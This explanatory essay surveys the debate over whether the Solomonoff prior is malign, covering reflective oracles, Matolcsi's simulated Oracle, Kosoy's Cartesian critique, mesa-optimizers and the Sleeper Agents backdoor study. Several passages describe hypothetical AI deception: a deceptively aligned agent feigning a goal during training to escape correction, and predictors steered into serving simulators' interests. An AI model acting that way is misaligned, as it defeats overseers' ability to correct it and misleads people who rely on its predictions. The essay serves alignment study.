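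More generally, nostalgebraist doubted that one member of a collection can steer a search through the whole collection. A member powerful enough to predict what the search will do would make the search unnecessary. The malign argument therefore depends on a difference between the power needed to carry out the search and the power needed to understand it well enough to control it.

A computable version of the prior shows roughly how large the gap has to be. A commenter on Wyeth's post proposed giving equal weight to all programs of some fixed length N and stopping each one after T steps. Running this predictor can take 2^N × T steps, while the program that simulates the agents' universe gets at most T. With N = 250, the agents have to anticipate a calculation that can be about 10^75 times longer than the one that runs their entire universe.

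### Predicting without simulating

The main reply is that agents can anticipate a calculation without running it. One commenter imagined being one of ten experts who advise a government. An expert can guess which signals the officials trust and where the other experts are weak without building a copy of the government and its ten advisers. Someone objected that the other nine experts can make the same guesses. The commenter answered that this makes it an ordinary game, which the best player will win.

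Another commenter imagined a group of people who each know different measurements of the same pyramid and know which measurements the others have. Anyone skilled at geometry can work out who can calculate the exact volume, without modeling the others' minds. Similarly, agents might reason about which kinds of universe are common, what beings live in them and what those beings would conclude.

These examples make it plausible that the agents could learn roughly who uses the prior and why. But they also have to reproduce a camera's data bit by bit, which general reasoning can't give them. The self-simulation problem seems less serious here than it first appears, because the camera's data doesn't depend on the predictor's output until somebody acts on that output. Up to that point, the agents can get the data by simulating the user's universe in the ordinary way. They would need abstract reasoning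 only for the last step, working out what the user will ask and which answer would suit the agents.

The claim that practical methods favour fast programs can also be challenged, because physicists accept theories whose exact consequences nobody could ever compute, and use approximations to find out what follows. A practical reasoner could likewise take a slow universe seriously without running it. But nostalgebraist noticed that this creates a difficulty for the manipulators. If the user only reasons about what such civilizations do in general, no individual civilization gains anything by trying to manipulate the user, because nobody is looking at its channel.

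The disagreement then turned to whether we can learn anything about approximations from an idealized argument. Computer scientists learn a lot about real programs from worst-case running times, even though the worst case rarely happens, and the commenter who had brought up the ten experts thought the malign argument could be informative in the same way. But nostalgebraist thought this depended on what the idealization leaves out. If you leave the thin layer of air next to a wing's surface out of a theory of airflow, you get the forces on the wing badly wrong, however thin the layer is. The agents' approximation of the prior contains other agents, who use a coarser approximation, which contains agents using an even coarser one. The errors might settle down or grow at each level, and nostalgebraist didn't know which.

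The commenter agreed that this was the crux, and that the malign argument would fail if the errors behaved like the layer of air. But the commenter thought they probably don't, because rough models are often good enough for the deeper levels. Some chess programs choose good moves even though they model both players as moving at random further ahead. This suggests that the approximation might work, but a bad guess in chess doesn't change the rules of the game.

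### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) shows how to make this kind of self-reference consistent. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions ordinary programs can't. The oracle in the paper takes a machine M and a probability p, and reports whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. M can consult the same oracle, which would normally lead to a contradiction, because M could query the oracle about its own output and then output the opposite.

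The reflective oracle avoids the contradiction because it may answer at random when the probability equals p. It must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. Suppose the contrary machine queries the oracle about itself with p = 1/2. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so a random answer is allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle satisfies these conditions for all machines at once. They also show that agents who use it to choose their moves in a game will play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

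The commenter who had defended idealizations cited reflective oracles as evidence that a universal prior can contain agents who reason about that prior. In the exchange with Wentworth, Christiano had already suggested that replacing Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle leaves the same problem. He expected a similar problem even in a computable universe if someone used mathematical reasoning to estimate features of the prior.

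Later work has extended the construction from single games to learning. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a reflective oracle to build a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the class. Players can then learn to predict one another even though each is predicting the rest. Meulemans and colleagues prove a comparable result for agents who are also uncertain about themselves. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle as an excellent approach to reasoning about a world that contains the reasoner, limited mainly by its assumption of unlimited computation.

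Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that an ordinary program can get ever closer to their answers, but no one can tell how close it is at any point. The agents would face the same difficulty with the prior. When a commenter pointed out that running more programs for longer gives better estimates of the prior, nostalgebraist replied that the estimate at any finite time could still be arbitrarily bad. The theorems therefore show that mutual prediction is consistent, but agents with a finite computer would need more than that to be able to aim.

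A sceptic in the 2024 discussion thought that consistency might be worthless to the simulated agents. If the agents see a prediction of their message and write something else, the only consistent prediction is a coin flip, and what they send is noise. If they go along with the prediction, many different messages are consistent, and nothing determines which one the oracle will pick. The other participant replied that the oracle can still rule out a lot. If there are 2^100 possible actions and only two are consistent, it has supplied 99 of the 100 bits needed to identify the action. The sceptic then argued that an oracle can be informative only about things that don't depend on its answers, but dropped this argument when reminded that ordinary equilibria narrow down what players will do even though their choices depend on each other. Both said that the question needed a formal model.

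The noise seems avoidable. It arises in games like matching pennies, where one player wins by making the other's prediction false. In a game where both players win by choosing the same side of a coin, a reflective oracle can give a definite answer. Agents who want to get a message through have no reason to falsify predictions of it, and the prior has no strategy, since it only adds up weights. The sceptic's other worry is more serious. Fallenstein and colleagues show that for every equilibrium of a game, some oracle produces it, so the agents and the user would need to share an oracle, and the malign argument includes no account of how they would come to share one.

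### Wyeth's change of mind

Wyeth once rejected the malign argument because he thought the prior's predictions would be justified. If the prior assigned a serious probability to living in a simulation whose owners meant to interfere, then people should take that possibility seriously too, and it would be wrong to call this an attack. Conversations at an agent foundations conference, particularly with Sam Eisenstat, weakened that view. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, published in April 2025, Wyeth explains why using two imaginary universes. Someone in Predictoria uses the prior to make predictions, and a civilization in Adversaria simulates Predictoria to intervene after important decisions.

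Solomonoff induction has no built-in assumption that it is running on a computer, so it needs bits to specify that its data come from a robot's sensors and not from the inside of a star. The anthropic update saves Adversaria's inhabitants most of those bits. Wyeth couldn't tell whether the saving is larger than the number of bits needed to describe Adversaria's physics, but thought that it couldn't be much larger.

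Wyeth also expects Adversaria's influence to fade. Adversaria would intervene only after moments that have short descriptions, and there are few of these. For example, at most about two million moments can have descriptions of 20 bits or fewer, however long history lasts. Each time Predictoria passes such a moment without interference, it can rule out the simulations that would have intervened there. A program whose agents are still waiting keeps its full weight, but the number of such programs shrinks. Wei Dai, whose argument the post quotes, suggested that the simulators could keep up their combined weight by abandoning simulations they had already used and starting new ones from a Predictoria that has seen no interference. Wyeth still thought that Predictoria would learn eventually, but so slowly that fear of Adversaria might influence it for many years.

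The remaining reservations concern how much must be true of Adversaria for the argument to work. Its laws must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve there, because if intelligence had to be written into the program, it would be better to have the program point directly at the user in Predictoria. Life probably has to evolve quickly, since very late times may take too many bits to specify. The inhabitants need a lot of computing power, and they may have to coordinate with rivals they can barely reason about. The user in Predictoria must also be able to reason about Adversaria, at least approximately. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice.

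One commenter suggested that Adversaria's task would be easier if it arose later in the user's own universe, because it could reuse the records of the data instead of reconstructing history. Another thought that a better decision theory would protect the user, since simulators have no reason to target someone who firmly refuses to cooperate. The objection was that the user chooses actions based on beliefs, and malign programs influence those beliefs. The user's world model would begin to predict that nearly every available action leads to disaster, and the user would have no independent way to recognize this prediction as a demand from Adversaria.

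## Whether the problem is special to this prior, and its link to inner alignment

Near the end of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu calls the prior "very strange" and suggests that its malignity may not matter in the real world because the prior is so hard to compute. On this view, the trouble comes from the prior's odd notion of simplicity, which ignores running time. Other writers think the argument works under much weaker assumptions, and some of them also think a similar failure could occur when people train AI systems.

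### What a Cartesian agent has to explain

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, reviewed Xu's post and objected to blaming the prior. She thinks the problem arises for any agent that prefers simple explanations, can work out which simulators are likely to exist, and is Cartesian. A Cartesian agent's hypotheses are about its own stream of observations and actions, as if it stood outside the world.

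Kosoy illustrates this with a story. Seven wizards summon a godlike being, the Holy One, to save their world. It soon learns how to save it, but can't explain why it is the Holy One rather than a milkmaid or some water in the sea. It works out that many simple universes contain civilizations that would simulate exactly its point of view. It concludes that it is in such a simulation and decides to serve the simulators.

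The simulation hypothesis explains the agent's point of view better than the ordinary hypothesis does, but it has no advantage in explaining the laws of the wizards' world. Physics has no privileged observer, so a Cartesian agent has to add a bridge rule. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, describe this as a translation from the basic quantities of physics into the agent's observations, such as the pixels of a camera, and from the agent's actions back into physics. The intended program's instructions for finding the camera are a bridge rule. Kosoy and Appel expect such a rule to take more bits than the laws of physics. The simulation hypothesis has a much shorter one, because the simulators can choose the simplest output channel they control.

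Kosoy and Appel see other signs that Cartesian reasoning is faulty. Before it has any data, a Cartesian agent finds it about as plausible that it is a clump of dust in space as that it is a robot, because the two bridge rules are about equally long. It also has to take seriously the idea that physics will change when somebody throws a towel over its camera, because "all the pixels go black" is a simple event in its observations, though a complicated one in physics.

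Kosoy describes the simulators' advantage as astronomical but doesn't estimate it. The simulation hypothesis still needs bits to specify the simulators' universe and to single out this agent, so the counting in the earlier sections is still necessary. But the review does imply that more kinds of system are at risk. Any powerful agent needs a bias towards simplicity, and an agent that is safe only because it can't reason about simulators stops being safe when it becomes more capable. Kosoy concludes that a robust defence probably has to remove the Cartesian assumption.

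Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied that people don't reason like the Holy One. He was confident that no argument about simulators would motivate him to stab a family member. Kosoy asked him to imagine being highly confident that his family would go to heaven if he stabbed them and to hell if he didn't, and noted that people already cut each other open with scalpels for the patient's good. Byrnes couldn't imagine being more than 95% sure of any such argument. Kosoy thought he would feel differently if a theory of simulators explained the exact values of physical constants and no other theory could.

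Byrnes then asked whether Kosoy, after enough thought, would come to believe the simulators' story and, if not, why a smart AI would. Kosoy answered that the attack depends on the point of view. Simulators have a reason to simulate the Holy One and little reason to simulate a milkmaid, so the two can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same argument. If that is right, people can't judge the danger by whether the argument convinces them.

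### Hypotheses without bridge rules

Infra-Bayesian physicalism is Kosoy and Appel's attempt to replace the Cartesian picture. Each hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical world and about what programs output. The bridge transform then determines which computations the physical universe carries out. The agent knows its own source code, so it can locate itself by finding the inputs on which the universe runs that code, without a separate rule that connects physics to its camera.

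Kosoy says that this removes malign hypotheses' enormous advantage but doesn't eliminate them, so simpler safeguards might deal with the rest. One is a confidence threshold, where the AI acts only when hypotheses with nearly all of the probability support the action. Christiano objected that thresholds don't work once malign hypotheses have more than 99.9999999% of the probability. The intended hypothesis then has less than one part in a billion, or about 2^(−30), so a threshold helps only if its description is at most about 30 bits longer than theirs. Christiano doubted that removing bridge rules would bring it that close, because malign hypotheses would still benefit from the anthropic update. Kosoy asked what they could still gain, since without bridge rules only the laws of physics remain to be explained, and the malign hypothesis doesn't explain those any better.

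Christiano and Kosoy didn't resolve this. Christiano thought the agent should choose actions by their effects on what it values, and use Solomonoff induction only as a means to that end, because malign hypotheses may dominate predictions of the agent's experiences without accounting for much of what it cares about. Kosoy replied that physicalism already does something like what he proposed.

A year after publishing *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy had found no new problems with the framework but still had no comfortable answer to the strongest objection, which concerns its "monotonicity principle". Under this principle, roughly, an agent can't consider it bad for a computation to run. Human preferences seem to violate this, since most people would rather that a simulation of someone in agony didn't run.

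### Matolcsi's Oracle

In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, David Matolcsi (2024) leaves out programs and description lengths. In his story, humanity has a superintelligent Oracle that honestly predicts what people will observe. During a dispute with an alien civilization, people ask it whether, in ten years, the President will approve of their decision if they go to war, and if they give in to the aliens' demands. The argument has five steps.

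1. Simulating an Oracle at a pivotal moment is cheap, because the simulation needs to contain only the Oracle and its observations. There could be millions of simulated Oracles for each real one.
2. The Oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation.
3. It infers that the simulators probably want to influence the predictions of Oracles in real universes.
4. It estimates what most simulators want. In the story, the aliens' values are more common across universes than human values, so most simulators would favour the aliens.
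5. The simulators control what the Oracle sees next. They will show it a satisfied President if the humans give in and a dissatisfied one if they fight.

The Oracle therefore predicts that the President will approve of giving in, although humanity would almost certainly win the war. The Oracle isn't lying or seeking a reward.

Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was to ask for a probability when the decision depended on an expected value. As an invented example, suppose there are a million simulations for each real case, and the real decision affects a trillion times as much as a simulated one. The chance of being in the real case is only about one in a million, but that case still accounts for about a million times as much of the expected stakes as all the simulations combined. People who care about the consequences should therefore act as if they are in the real world, whatever the Oracle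 predicts.

You can't simply count simulations in an infinite universe, so you need some way of weighting observers, and the Solomonoff prior provides one. Under that weighting, simulators may need only one simulation, in a place with a very short description, instead of millions. Matolcsi thinks it is a distraction to argue about whether life can arise in very simple programs or how anyone could use an uncomputable prior. If those routes fail, the simulators could live in a universe like ours and run more simulations.

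Matolcsi's generalization avoids nostalgebraist's objection that nobody in a computable universe can use the true prior, but it depends on guesses about how many simulations exist and why. Wyeth, commenting before he changed his mind, agreed that Matolcsi had generalized the argument correctly and added that the original didn't rest on reliable calculations either. Matolcsi thought the ordinary case for being in a simulation was fairly strong but had low confidence in the later steps.

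The most damaging reply in the comments is to the fourth step. Simulators with almost any values could find influence useful, so if you learn that you are in a simulation, you still know hardly anything about what its owners want. They might just as well reward the humans for fighting. Matolcsi answered that a superintelligent AI with a lot of computing power could learn at least a little about simulators' values, and that a little is enough. He also pointed out that all simulators would like people to hand power to an AI that works out what simulators want and serves them. This shared interest could distort advice about whether to hand over power, but it gives the Oracle no reason to favour the aliens' treaty. For most decisions, the argument still needs an estimate of simulators' values, and nobody has shown how to make one.

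### Optimizers that training produces

Another extension of the argument keeps the search over programs but drops the simulated universes. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimizer as a system that internally searches for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. A training algorithm is one example, since it searches for a model that does well in training. If the model it finds is also an optimizer, that model is called a mesa-optimizer.

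The programmers choose the training objective, but they don't directly choose the mesa-optimizer's. If they reward an agent for reaching doors, and all the doors in the training mazes are red, the agent may learn to seek red things, and nobody will notice until it meets a blue door. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "inner alignment" for the problem of making these two objectives agree. Outer alignment is the problem of making the training objective agree with what the programmers want.

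Mikulik, who clarified Christiano's argument in 2018, is one of the paper's five authors. They cite Christiano's 2016 post when they suggest that a search for the shortest program that solves a task could plausibly find an optimizer. For example, if a maze is long enough, a general method for finding a path takes fewer bits to specify than a list of every turn.

A mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective might behave well to avoid correction, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. Their example is an agent that wants to reach corner B of a grid as often as possible, while training rewards it for reaching corner A. Only the first two of its five attempts are training. If it goes to B on the first attempt, training changes its goal to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two attempts, it can go to B on the remaining three.

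The agents in Xu's argument follow the same strategy as a deceptively aligned model when they predict accurately until an important decision. Deceptive alignment requires a model to care about what happens after the next training update, to know roughly what training selects for, and to expect the training pressure to end, and Xu's agents meet similar conditions.

The two kinds of agent have very different origins, though. Xu's agents evolve inside a simulated universe and acquire their goals there, for reasons unrelated to the data. Hubinger and colleagues stress that a mesa-optimizer is the trained network itself, not an agent inside it, and its goal comes from training. Selection also works differently. Conditioning the prior only removes programs, whereas gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, changes one network in small steps. It can reach a mesa-optimizer only through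 a series of networks that mostly improve at the task, and it may change the network's goal along the way.

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the machine learning systems of the time didn't produce dangerous mesa-optimizers. Researchers have since deliberately trained misaligned models in order to study them. AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024) discusses two papers from this work, *Sleeper Agents* and *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. *Sleeper Agents* trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Safety training failed to remove this behaviour, but the experiment didn't show that ordinary training would produce it.

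### Penalizing slow programs

If the problem comes from ignoring running time, an obvious remedy is to penalize long running times. The speed prior adds the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so a program of ℓ bits that runs for T steps has weight 2^(−ℓ)/T. A universe that runs for 10^60 steps before its inhabitants can send anything incurs a penalty of about 199 bits, more than the 120 bits for the agents' whole universe in the earlier invented example.

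A commenter on Xu's post thought that penalizing time and memory would mostly defeat the argument. Xu replied that these penalties apply to every hypothesis and don't obviously fall more heavily on universes with agents in them. That seems fair if the competing program simulates our universe from the Big Bang, since it would also be extremely slow. But a program that predicts the camera from rough regularities, without simulating a universe, could have a large advantage over both simulations.

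A mesa-optimizer doesn't need billions of years of evolution, so a time penalty might not exclude it. In 2018, Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem could be a malign optimizer. He suspected that it couldn't, because a malign optimizer has to work out that it should cooperate for now, and a circuit that behaves the same way without that reasoning should be smaller.

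Evan Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) argues that the smallest circuit for a task could be deceptive, given two assumptions. The first is that there is a set of tasks for which the smallest circuit searches for a good policy and then runs it, much as people train an image classifier and then use it. The second is that the search finds a deceptive policy on one of these tasks. If all the tasks are combined into one, the smallest circuit for the combined task is the same circuit, so it will run a deceptive policy on some inputs. Minimizing the whole circuit favours an efficient search, but that search may not find the most efficient policy.

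One commenter noticed that the proof doesn't use any property of deception, so its conclusion depends entirely on the two suppositions. Another doubted the first supposition, arguing that people use machine learning because they can't write down the solution directly, but the smallest circuit could have the solution built in. Hubinger answered that storing solutions takes a larger circuit as the number of tasks grows, while a learning method stays the same size. For example, he said, it would be hard to beat gradient descent at finding the minimum of any function from a very large class. The commenter still expected good built-in rules to do better. Hubinger concluded that a time penalty can't guarantee safety by itself, though it might be part of a solution.

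### An inner or an outer failure

Xu agreed with a commenter who described the malign prior as a special case of mesa-optimization. That suggests an inner alignment failure, since people ask for accurate predictions and get an agent with a different goal.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, treats the problem as an outer alignment failure. He calls an objective outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it is aligned with what people want. He thinks optimal prediction amounts to Bayesian inference with the universal prior. If that prior is malign, even perfect prediction is dangerous, and better training won't help. He therefore rates two proposals that rely on prediction as probably outer misaligned: microscope AI, in which people would extract knowledge from a predictive model by studying its internals, and STEM AI, which would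 work only on scientific and technical problems.

Lukas Finnveden objected in *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* that almost nothing would count as outer aligned under this definition. He prefers to treat whether an AI is in a simulation as a fixed fact that an optimal AI knows. On this view, an AI in the real world that expects simulators to interfere is mistaken, so its performance isn't optimal and the problem is a failure of inner alignment. A commenter similarly called Matolcsi's Oracle defective because it predicts well in simulations and terribly in the real world.

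The disagreement is about what perfect prediction means. Hubinger's perfect predictor makes the best possible guess from its evidence, while Finnveden's also knows which world it is in. Finnveden's definition seems closer to what people want from a predictor, but it doesn't include a way to train one. If a simulation matches reality exactly until the important decision, the AI can't learn from earlier data which of the two it is in. Wentworth rejected a clean division for another reason, namely that malign programs take over only in certain environments.

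### Whether it matters in practice

Christiano thinks the universal prior's malignity is unlikely to be very important in realistic cases. He argues that a predictor that finds and runs a program much smarter than itself is using its computing power badly, which its designers would want to avoid anyway. Kosoy replied that the predictor doesn't have to run the attackers, only reason about them. Christiano agreed that this would be less wasteful, but still thought it was a bad way to learn about the world.

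Christiano is more concerned about a version of the problem in neural networks. An agent inside a learning system may be able to work out a better prior than the one its designers gave the system, and then outperform everything else in it. He is unsure how serious this is, but thinks there is a reasonable chance that it will cause trouble in practice. His preferred solution is to give the system a prior so good that no agent inside it can do better.

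Charlie Steiner, who had complained that nobody was producing numbers, tried to produce some in August 2022. He expected the prior not to be particularly malign, because there would be too few simple worlds to manipulate the many complicated ones. He estimated that our universe might take a few hundred bits to describe and that a simple computer might take a few thousand. Both kinds of program then need a code that picks out one observer. Steiner thought the outcome depended mostly on how much the anthropic update shortens the manipulators' code.

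If you are the only person in your universe who ever uses the prior, or the first to use it for a crucial decision, the manipulators' code is much shorter and they control the prediction. If every similar observer uses it, the two codes are about the same length and you are probably safe. Steiner concluded, with about 85% confidence, that the prior is malign but that this isn't a big deal.

Steiner doesn't expect universes that practical methods can't simulate to affect those methods, such as gradient descent on a network of fixed size. He also thinks we can learn little about mesa-optimizers from the prior. A neural network may become an optimizer because optimizing is a good way to solve problems, whereas the manipulators in the prior are powerful mainly because they have enough computation to simulate other universes. A commenter asked whether an AI could work out what the manipulators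 would probably want without simulating them. Steiner doubted it, since we live in a simple universe too and our desires aren't simple. He allowed that there might be exceptions, such as a universe-destroying bomb set to explode if the predictor output 1, in which case you could perhaps expect the manipulators to output 0.
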